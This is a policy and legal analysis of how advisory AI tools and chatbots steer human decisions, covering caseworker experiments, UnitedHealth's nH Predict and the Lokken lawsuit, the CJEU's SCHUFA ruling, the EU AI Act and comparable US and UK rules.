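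In the second experiment, time pressure did not noticeably increase the assistant's influence, though one might expect a rushed caseworker to defer more. Some people had only 30 seconds per problem. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, this limit lowered accuracy by about 8 or 9 points whether the assistant was right or wrong, so accuracy remained nearly 60 points higher when the assistant was right.

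Members of the public solved these puzzles, and a caseworker who knows the rules has more knowledge to draw on. Suggestions still steered the caseworkers in Los Angeles more than they steered the people in the first experiment, perhaps because the suggestions appeared automatically and the caseworkers could not avoid seeing them.

### Training and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey's review was pessimistic about training reviewers to avoid these problems, and the weak effect of experience in Los Angeles gives little reason for more optimism. Teaching caseworkers more about SNAP would still help. But if they kept following 55 percent of suggestions regardless of what they knew, a course that raised their own accuracy by 10 points would raise their accuracy with the chatbot by only 4.5.

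A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes isn't much use either. Gosciak and colleagues did not test warnings, but they cite earlier research that found limited evidence that warnings work and a risk that they also make people doubt correct answers. A caseworker who already accepts and rejects suggestions with little regard for whether they are right needs to know which ones to doubt, and a general warning doesn't identify them.

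### Showing uncertainty and sources

Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is overall. This would probably raise average accuracy, but it would do so by weakening the human check. Suppose a caseworker who would answer 49 percent of questions correctly on her own learns that the chatbot is right 85 percent of the time. Unless she can tell which questions she is more likely to get right than the chatbot, she would do best to accept every suggestion. She would then get 85 percent right, compared with about 69 percent if she followed suggestions as often as the caseworkers in the experiment did, but she would never catch the chatbot's errors.

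An agency that cares only about the average might accept that trade-off. It would then be more honest for the agency to say that the chatbot makes the decisions, and to put its effort into testing the chatbot.

A confidence score for each answer could do better, because the caseworker could use it to decide which answers to check. The scores have to be well calibrated, so that answers scored at 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier work found that even such scores can fail to improve accuracy when people and models tend to make the same mistakes. If the chatbot and the caseworker both have trouble with a rule, the score may lead her to check a question that she can't answer either.

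Gosciak and colleagues are more hopeful about word-for-word quotations from the policy manual, which would let caseworkers check the rule themselves, and are testing whether these improve accuracy. The main obstacle to checking is time. Caseworkers in the experiment spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so those with the chatbot weren't taking extra time to check its answers. For questions with serious consequences, such as whether someone is eligible, they suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all.

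Confidence scores and quoted rules do not show a caseworker what an answer leaves out. A chatbot could correctly assign high confidence to Ruth's eligibility for Medicaid and quote the right rule without mentioning SNAP.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first could help them catch omissions, because a caseworker who has read the file without the summary may think of benefits that the summary leaves out. None of the experiments here tested this.

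The savings-bank study is the closest, since the bankers gave their own recommendations before they saw the AI's rating. After seeing it, they moved towards the AI but kept a good deal of their own judgement, and their final recommendations were no more accurate than the AI's. Yang and colleagues had no group of bankers who saw the AI's rating first, so the study can't show whether the order made the bankers more independent.

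The more dependable benefit of having reviewers write down their answer first is that their employer can use this record to see how often they changed it after seeing the machine's recommendation, and whether the changes were improvements. The Polish job centres could not have learned this from their override rate. The drawback is that reviewers have to do the whole assessment before getting any help, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

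### Rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested a stronger remedy. Some people earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people without rewards or feedback.

That sounds like a large improvement in checking, but the percentage of correct answers gives a less encouraging picture.

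| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |

Rewards and feedback helped people solve more problems correctly in every condition, including the one with no assistant, but the assistant's answer still influenced them almost as much. Compared with having no assistant, wrong advice lowered scores by about 19 points among people given rewards and feedback and by about 12 among the others. The figures without the assistant are less precise because they rest on a single problem per person.

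Few reviewers get feedback this good. A caseworker who gives a client wrong advice may find out months later or never, and if the client doesn't apply, there is no result to hear about. An employer could supply some of the missing feedback by planting known errors among the recommendations and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

Employers also set the rewards, which can discourage staff from checking a recommendation. The bankers were paid for being right, whereas a Polish clerk had little to gain from changing a profile. Some reviewers at American health insurers have reportedly faced direct pressure to stay close to an algorithm's estimate.

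## Health insurance: the nH Predict estimate of care length

The most detailed public account of such pressure concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought the program's owner, naviHealth, in 2020. nH Predict is not a chatbot, but naviHealth describes it much as operators describe advisory agents, calling it a guide and saying that doctors use other criteria to decide on coverage.

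naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. A typical patient has had a stroke or broken a hip and goes from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days of this for people who need skilled care every day, and Medicare Advantage has to cover the same basic benefits. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they save money when patients leave sooner.

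### From the estimate to the denial

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in four 2023 articles for the health news site STAT. The articles, available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, rely on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The two accounts largely agree on the steps but disagree about how much the estimate matters at each one.

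A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. nH Predict compares these details with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates the length of stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated 17 days.

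The coordinator then sets dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies for care. UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict helps with this but that coordinators use their own clinical judgement. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth told coordinators to time the checks so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted date. Even by UnitedHealth Group's account, the estimate influences when someone considers whether payment should stop.

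At each check, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who works for naviHealth. Only these doctors can deny care, and UnitedHealth says they do so without relying on nH Predict. In at least one case, a doctor did cite it. The program gave Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director mentioned that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". (This was in 2019, when UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was another company.)

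A patient can appeal to an outside reviewer, but winning cancels only that one denial. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost a third a few days later. A former case manager said that naviHealth almost always issued a new denial after a patient won. The company said it had reasons for repeat denials, such as a family finishing a wheelchair ramp, and that it sometimes disagreed with the outside reviewer.

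naviHealth also used routing to control who got into a nursing home in the first place. Until November 2023, coordinators could not approve requests from certain groups, including most people who already lived in nursing homes, and had to send them to the doctors. Employees said the doctors almost always refused. naviHealth disputed this, but also said it didn't know its own denial rates.

### The 1 percent target

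According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth wanted case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict estimated. In 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them were supposed to stay for a total of less than 101 days.

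The 1 percent limit leaves little room. The case manager responsible for the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients. If nH Predict had given each of them 17 days, the total would have been 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. One patient staying an extra week would have put the case manager over the limit, unless others left early.

Early departures counted toward the 2023 target, so it didn't rule out extensions. If the estimates were right on average, long and short stays would roughly cancel out. But a case manager missed the target when patients stayed too long, so the safest way to meet it was to press for discharge.

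Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing its performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. She and two others said the company turned down most of their requests for longer stays. naviHealth said it used the target as one of several performance measures and did not apply it to individual patients' care. UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

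The target also makes it harder to tell whether the estimates were good. A low override rate in the Polish job centres could have meant that clerks agreed with the computer, but naviHealth staff may have kept patients' stays close to the estimates only to meet their target. If the company adds those stays to its database, later estimates will look accurate partly because staff followed the earlier ones.

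### Denial rates in the Senate inquiry

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, contains figures the staff obtained from UnitedHealth's insurance business and two competitors. The table gives the percentage of requests for advance approval that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans initially denied.

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
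|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7 | 22.7 |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4 | 12.6 |

The increases are large and come from the company's own data, but they concern requests to enter a facility, while the target was for how long people stayed. The report doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increases, and its only source on staff targets is STAT.

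The program may have had some role in admissions. A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described coordinators using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied the program made these decisions. In its 2026 filing, the company says coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of admission reviews since May 2023, which suggests they did before.

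The subcommittee also found minutes about a different UnitedHealth tool, which could approve a request or set it aside for staff but could not deny it. In early tests, reviews got faster and denials went up. According to the minutes, denials rose because the new process found evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. That may be right, but a tool that cannot deny requests can still increase denials.

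### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to fire staff who didn't follow it. They also allege the company paid the few claims that got close to the end of the appeals process, so that no patient could finish it and go to court. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

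In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed because they depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which state that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. Courts treat allegations as true when deciding which claims can go ahead, so Tunheim did not rule on whether they are true.

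The remaining dispute is therefore close to the question of who made the de facto decision. UnitedHealth says a doctor made every denial. The court has not yet ruled on whether a doctor's denial would be enough if the doctor had simply gone along with the estimate.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also show how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, but it can withhold the source code. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

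The case is still far from trial. In May, the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota asked both sides in September to propose new ones (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The patients argue that they paid too much for their plans (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

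A similar case against Humana, another naviHealth client, is also going ahead in part after the *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) dismissed some claims.

### Reversals on appeal

The patients also allege that more than 90 percent of denials are overturned on appeal. By September 2026, social media posts had turned this into an AI with a 90 percent error rate, as Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, recounts. But a reversal rate covers only the denials that somebody appealed. If $a$ is the share of denials that patients appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of the other denials that were wrong, then the error rate for all denials is

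$$e = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

Across Medicare Advantage, patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2022. With $a$ at 10 percent and $r$ at 90 percent, the error rate could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a rate nearer the lower end, though some may be too ill to appeal.

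This calculation also assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that insurers may reverse a denial to avoid losing at the next stage, which would lower a plan's quality rating.

A better method is to check a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that the health department's inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13 percent met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and doesn't isolate nH Predict. To find the program's error rate, someone would have to compare its estimates with the days of care patients needed, including patients who never received a denial.

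### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches, which raised the question of whether they looked at the cases at all.

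Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI and helps it pay for common, inexpensive services faster. It added that the check comes after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The timing does limit the harm, though a patient may still get a bill. But it doesn't show that the doctors made the decisions, and nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Review times would be weaker evidence at naviHealth, where a doctor could study a file for an hour and still settle on the predicted date.

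### Medicare's rule and state laws

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of the specific individual", not on software that ignores them. The federal agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but can't end care based on that prediction alone. A clinician has to reassess the patient first.

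This wording applies to a tool that only advises, but its effect is limited. An insurer can't give the predicted date as its reason for a denial. But a doctor who accepts the date and then cites Medicare's criteria would appear to comply, and the wording doesn't limit staff targets or the timing of reviews. The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended stronger rules to keep predictive tools from influencing reviewers too much, since reviewers may face pressure to accept the software's recommendations without scrutiny.

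Several states have passed laws that require a clinician to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who has considered the individual patient may do so. Texas prohibits using automated systems to make a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required medical directors to review each denial themselves and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

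UnitedHealth describes a process in which only doctors deny care, which would seem to meet most of these requirements. California's law may reach further, because it also bars software from supplanting clinicians' decision-making, which a tool could do without formally deciding anything. Arizona's law deals with advice most directly, but the word "solely" still allows a doctor to rely heavily on that advice.

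None of these laws is likely to help the patients in the Minnesota case. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state law except on licensing and insurers' solvency, which is also why most of the patients' legal claims failed.

### Chatbots that handle claims

In other kinds of insurance, chatbots already handle claims. Customers of Lemonade, an American company that sells renters' and home insurance, report losses to a chatbot called AI Jim. Lemonade said in its 2020 prospectus that AI Jim handled about a third of claims from start to finish, either paying or declining them. After public criticism in 2021, the company said it does not let AI reject claims automatically.

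A chatbot could also discourage claims without rejecting any. In a training document, naviHealth told case managers to mention the likely discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient. If a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case managers were to cite the outcomes of similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. A chatbot could have the same conversation with every patient, and those it persuaded to leave on the predicted date would have no denial to appeal.

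## The SCHUFA judgment and legal tests of who decides

The Minnesota court has yet to rule on who really made UnitedHealth's decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered a similar question about credit scores. Although a credit score is a number sent from one company to another rather than a conversation, the company that calculated it made the same defence that the operator of an advisory agent would make, which is that it only supplied information and somebody else decided.

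### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It calculates this probability by comparing each person with people who have similar characteristics, then sends the score to banks and other businesses. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

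OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It would not say which details went into the score or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint.

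### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

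The CJEU reads this as a ban, not just a right that people can choose to use. A company can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains, which matters for people who never find out that a machine affected their case.

### Why the score was a decision

The CJEU rejected the argument that SCHUFA only prepared a decision and that Article 22 could therefore apply only to the lender. It relied partly on the wording of the law. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the Court held that the term was broad enough to cover calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The effect on people was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

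The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The lender might have to explain it, but couldn't, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The Court therefore ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. This means that the credit agency, not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22, as privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

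A SCHUFA score still counts as a decision even if a loan officer at the bank reads every file, provided that low scores almost always lead to refusals. The Court looked for automation at the point where SCHUFA calculated the score, not where the bank replied to the applicant. The Polish job centres' profiles would probably have counted too, since clerks reportedly almost never changed them.

The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German law on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did, so the judgment did not itself outlaw credit scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about that authorisation, because the law regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies calculate them.

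### How strong is the evidence of reliance?

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the ruling depends on the factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. An agency whose customers treat the score as one factor among several could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The refusal rate is imperfect evidence as well. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway because of their incomes, the score changed only five outcomes. The override rate has the same problem. A better test would give loan officers identical applications with different scores and compare their decisions.

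Still, a court could reasonably start with the refusal rate, because lenders already have the figures and few are likely to have run the experiment.

### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the same court set out what people can demand to know about an automated decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman in Austria whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, found that she wasn't creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her when she asked suggested that her credit was very good.

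The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling the person how far the result would have changed with different personal data may satisfy this right. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not, because neither is short and clear enough to help most people.

A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. If it believes an explanation would reveal them, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

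The words "actually applied" matter for a chatbot because, if an operator asks a language model why it gave a certain answer, the model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it arrived at the answer. The operator could explain the advice more reliably by rerunning the conversation several times with one detail changed, such as the customer's income, and reporting whether the advice changed. That would also be close to the kind of explanation the Court said could be sufficient.

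However, the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions under Article 22. Before a borrower can claim it, somebody has to establish that the chatbot made a decision.

### A chatbot that advises against applying

Suppose Lukas, who lives in Leipzig, wants to borrow €6,000 for a used car. He tells his bank's chatbot what he earns and that he missed two credit-card payments last year. The chatbot replies that the bank is unlikely to approve a loan after two missed payments and suggests that he try again in a year. In fact, the bank turns people down only after three missed payments and would have approved his loan. Lukas doesn't apply and borrows from the car dealer at a higher rate.

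The table compares his case with OQ's.

| | SCHUFA's score | The chatbot's advice to Lukas |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation of the person | Probability of repaying debts | Forecast based on his missed payments |
| Effect | The lender refuses the loan | He goes without the bank's loan |
| Who acts on the output | The lender | Lukas |
| Evidence of reliance | Refusals after low scores | Discouraging chats with no later application |
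| Recorded refusal | Yes | No |
| Who could explain the output | SCHUFA | The bank |

The chatbot's evaluation of Lukas and its effect on him fit the CJEU's reasoning well. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's economic situation or reliability, and the chatbot did this when it predicted the bank's answer from Lukas's missed payments. Losing the loan affected him as much as a formal refusal would have.

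The ruling fits less easily here because Lukas acted on the advice himself. It covers a score that goes to a third party, and Lukas isn't one. The bank could argue that he was free to apply and that nobody can be subject to a decision they made themselves.

But this was the bank's own chatbot, telling him what the bank would do. If Lukas had filled in an online form and software had rejected it, Article 22 would clearly have applied, since the GDPR's preamble uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It would be odd if the bank could avoid the rule by giving him the same answer a minute before he applied. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly to prevent that kind of circumvention, so Lukas would have a reasonable but not certain case.

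His case would be weaker against a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the bank. Its guess about what the bank will do is more like a friend's opinion than a refusal, even if he relies on it just as much.

The missing refusal is a practical problem more than a legal one. Lukas has no letter to contest and doesn't know that the chatbot was wrong. But because Article 22 is a ban that applies without a complaint, a data protection authority could investigate on its own. It could ask the bank how many customers applied after the chatbot had discouraged them, and how many of the others the bank would have accepted. (Some lending laws also deal directly with lenders that discourage people from applying.)

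Article 22 is much less useful against omissions. If Dana's assistant left out the hardship loan because its documents didn't cover it, every customer got the same incomplete answer, and it would be hard to argue that the assistant evaluated Dana in particular. So although the omission hurt her, there may have been no decision about her for Article 22 to regulate.

### The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

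The EU's AI Act avoids some of these problems because it classifies systems by their intended use. Nobody has to prove that a lender or a borrower followed the output. The systems it lists as high-risk include those that:

- evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except to detect fraud
- assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- evaluate, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim these.

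Car and home insurance are not on the list.

The Act will require companies that develop high-risk systems to manage the risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use a listed system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people about it. When an organisation bases a significant decision about someone on such a system's output, the Act also gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role. This right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a caseworker rejected after reading a machine's recommendation.

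The rules on human oversight require developers to build high-risk systems so that the staff who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone will probably achieve little, since even training doesn't prevent this bias.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human's assessment, or do a preparatory task for an assessment.

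The exemption for preparatory tasks looks like the argument that SCHUFA lost, but a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. A credit score is a profile, so a credit agency can't claim the exemption by arguing that it only prepares the lender's decision. The exemption probably does cover software that sorts incoming loan documents by type.

An advisory agent may also avoid the rules by not being on the high-risk list. If a chatbot run for a public authority asks for someone's age and income and then tells them whether they qualify for a benefit, it is evaluating eligibility and probably profiling them. A chatbot that only explains the general rules is probably doing neither. An agency that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has a reason to stop its chatbot from asking about people's circumstances. But those questions could have revealed that Ruth, who asked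 only about Medicaid, also qualified for food assistance.

### Delays to the AI Act and changes to Article 22

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but for the uses listed above they now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from the rest because they had to act before the August deadline. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed to agree in April but reached a deal in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports.

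The same package would change Article 22 of the GDPR, but lawmakers have not finished that part. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal moved the article away from a ban with limited exceptions. The member states were also reluctant to make this change. A Council draft from April kept the ban and its exceptions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

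That draft would still make the exception for contracts easier to use. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could automate more of its lending decisions, although customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention. The change wouldn't affect what counts as a decision, so the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would still hold.

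The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can start only when the Parliament has a position too (Lexie White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and it had none in late October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). On 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to give up citizens' rights for the sake of simpler rules (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). For now, Article 22 remains as it was when the CJEU interpreted it.

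### California, Colorado and Britain

Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen different wording, and the differences matter most when a person stands between the machine and the outcome.

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a company uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

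A doctor who signs off denials in 1.2 seconds each would clearly fail this test. The German bankers in the savings-bank study would probably pass it, even though they did no better than chance when they disagreed with the AI. The test is whether a person could decide and looked at the evidence, not whether their involvement improved the outcome.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the human uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025. The final rules cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not insurance. Much ordinary bank lending also falls outside them, because California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial-privacy law already covers.

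Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It covered AI output that helps make an important decision and could alter the result, even if a human makes the final choice. Important decisions included whether someone gets a loan, insurance or an essential government service, and at what cost or on what terms. The act generally exempted chatbots that give information, referrals and recommendations if their terms of use forbid harmful content. However, a chatbot lost the exemption if it was a substantial factor in one of these decisions, which comes close to the idea of a de facto decision maker.

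Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May passed a narrower replacement due to take effect in January 2027. The new law seems to apply when technology materially influences an important decision, so it should still cover some advice to human decision makers.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Companies can generally make such decisions if they inform people and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

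The British wording rules out a reviewer who simply clicks "approve". How it applies to Dana is less clear. She was involved in choosing the five-year loan, so the bank could say that she provided the meaningful human involvement. The rule makes more sense if it refers to someone on the bank's side, since it is meant to protect the person the decision affects.

| Law | What triggers it | A gap for advisory agents |
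|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after the SCHUFA case | An automated evaluation on which another party draws strongly | The customer may be the one who follows the advice |
| EU AI Act | A system intended for a listed use | A chatbot that only explains general rules |
| California | Output used without a qualified human reviewer | A qualified reviewer who usually follows the output |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Output that helps make a decision and could alter it | A customer's own choice not to apply may not count |
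| Britain | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The law could treat the customer as the human involved |

### Would a broad test cover every useful adviser?

The main objection to wording like Colorado's is that it covers too much. Advice is useful only if it can alter a decision, so a law covering any advice that could alter one would seem to cover all good advice. It could treat a charity's benefits calculator much like a credit score. Operators might respond by making their chatbots say less. A chatbot that refuses to discuss eligibility avoids making decisions, but as the Pennsylvania experiment showed, many people don't claim benefits that nobody tells them about.

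This is a serious objection to Colorado's original wording but not to the SCHUFA judgment, which applies only when an automated system evaluates a particular person, the effect is significant, and someone else relies strongly on the result. That test may even be too narrow. About two thirds of investors in the fund experiment chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, and the Los Angeles caseworkers seemed to follow just over half of suggestions. The advice changed many choices, but both figures are far below "almost all cases".

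Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself, because people also follow a good comparison website most of the time. A more useful difference is that the website shows them the alternatives, with prices, so they can see what they are turning down. Dana and Lukas could not. None of the five laws has a trigger that asks, as the practical test for a de facto decision does, whether anyone was likely to notice. (The line between financial information and regulated advice doesn't provide one either, since it mainly depends on what the adviser says.)

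How broad a test should be also depends on its legal consequences. Article 22 bans the decisions it covers, with a few exceptions, so judges have good reason to apply it only when the machine nearly always determines the outcome. A broad test would do less damage if it only required operators to keep transcripts and check whether their agent changes what people choose. Even that would burden a small charity, so a law could reasonably start with banks, insurers and public agencies, which already keep records of who applied and what they received.

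## Regulators and general-purpose chatbots: Britain's Mills Review

Unlike the laws above, which mostly depend on how much a machine contributed to a decision, British financial rules depend more on what kind of help a customer got and who gave it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, enforces the advice boundary, the legal line between general information about money and regulated advice. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can give advice that a bank would need the FCA's permission to give, but the FCA doesn't regulate the chatbot.

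### One question, three answers

Consider Owen, who is 45 and has £30,000 in a savings account that pays very little interest. He asks his bank whether he should invest some of it. The bank could answer in three ways.

| Kind of help | Example | The bank's duty | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | "Shares have usually grown faster than savings over long periods, but they can fall." | Be clear, fair and not misleading | Owen can complain that the information misled him, but not that the bank picked the wrong product for him |
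| Targeted support | "People with large savings and no costly debts could consider our balanced fund." | Get FCA permission and design the suggestion for a group of similar customers | He can complain to the bank, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Personal recommendation | "Given your income, your mortgage and your plan to retire at 60, put £15,000 in this fund." | Get FCA permission, learn about Owen's circumstances and recommend only what suits him | He can complain to the bank, then to the Ombudsman |

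The Ombudsman settles disputes between customers and financial firms free of charge. If a firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can compensate customers for its bad investment advice, and the scheme should cover targeted support too. Whichever answer the bank gives, it also has to follow the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers.

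Targeted support is the newest of the three. The government began reviewing the advice boundary in December 2022, according to research for the FCA, and firms have been able to offer targeted support since April 2026. It covers only pensions and investments, so Dana's bank couldn't use it to suggest a loan.

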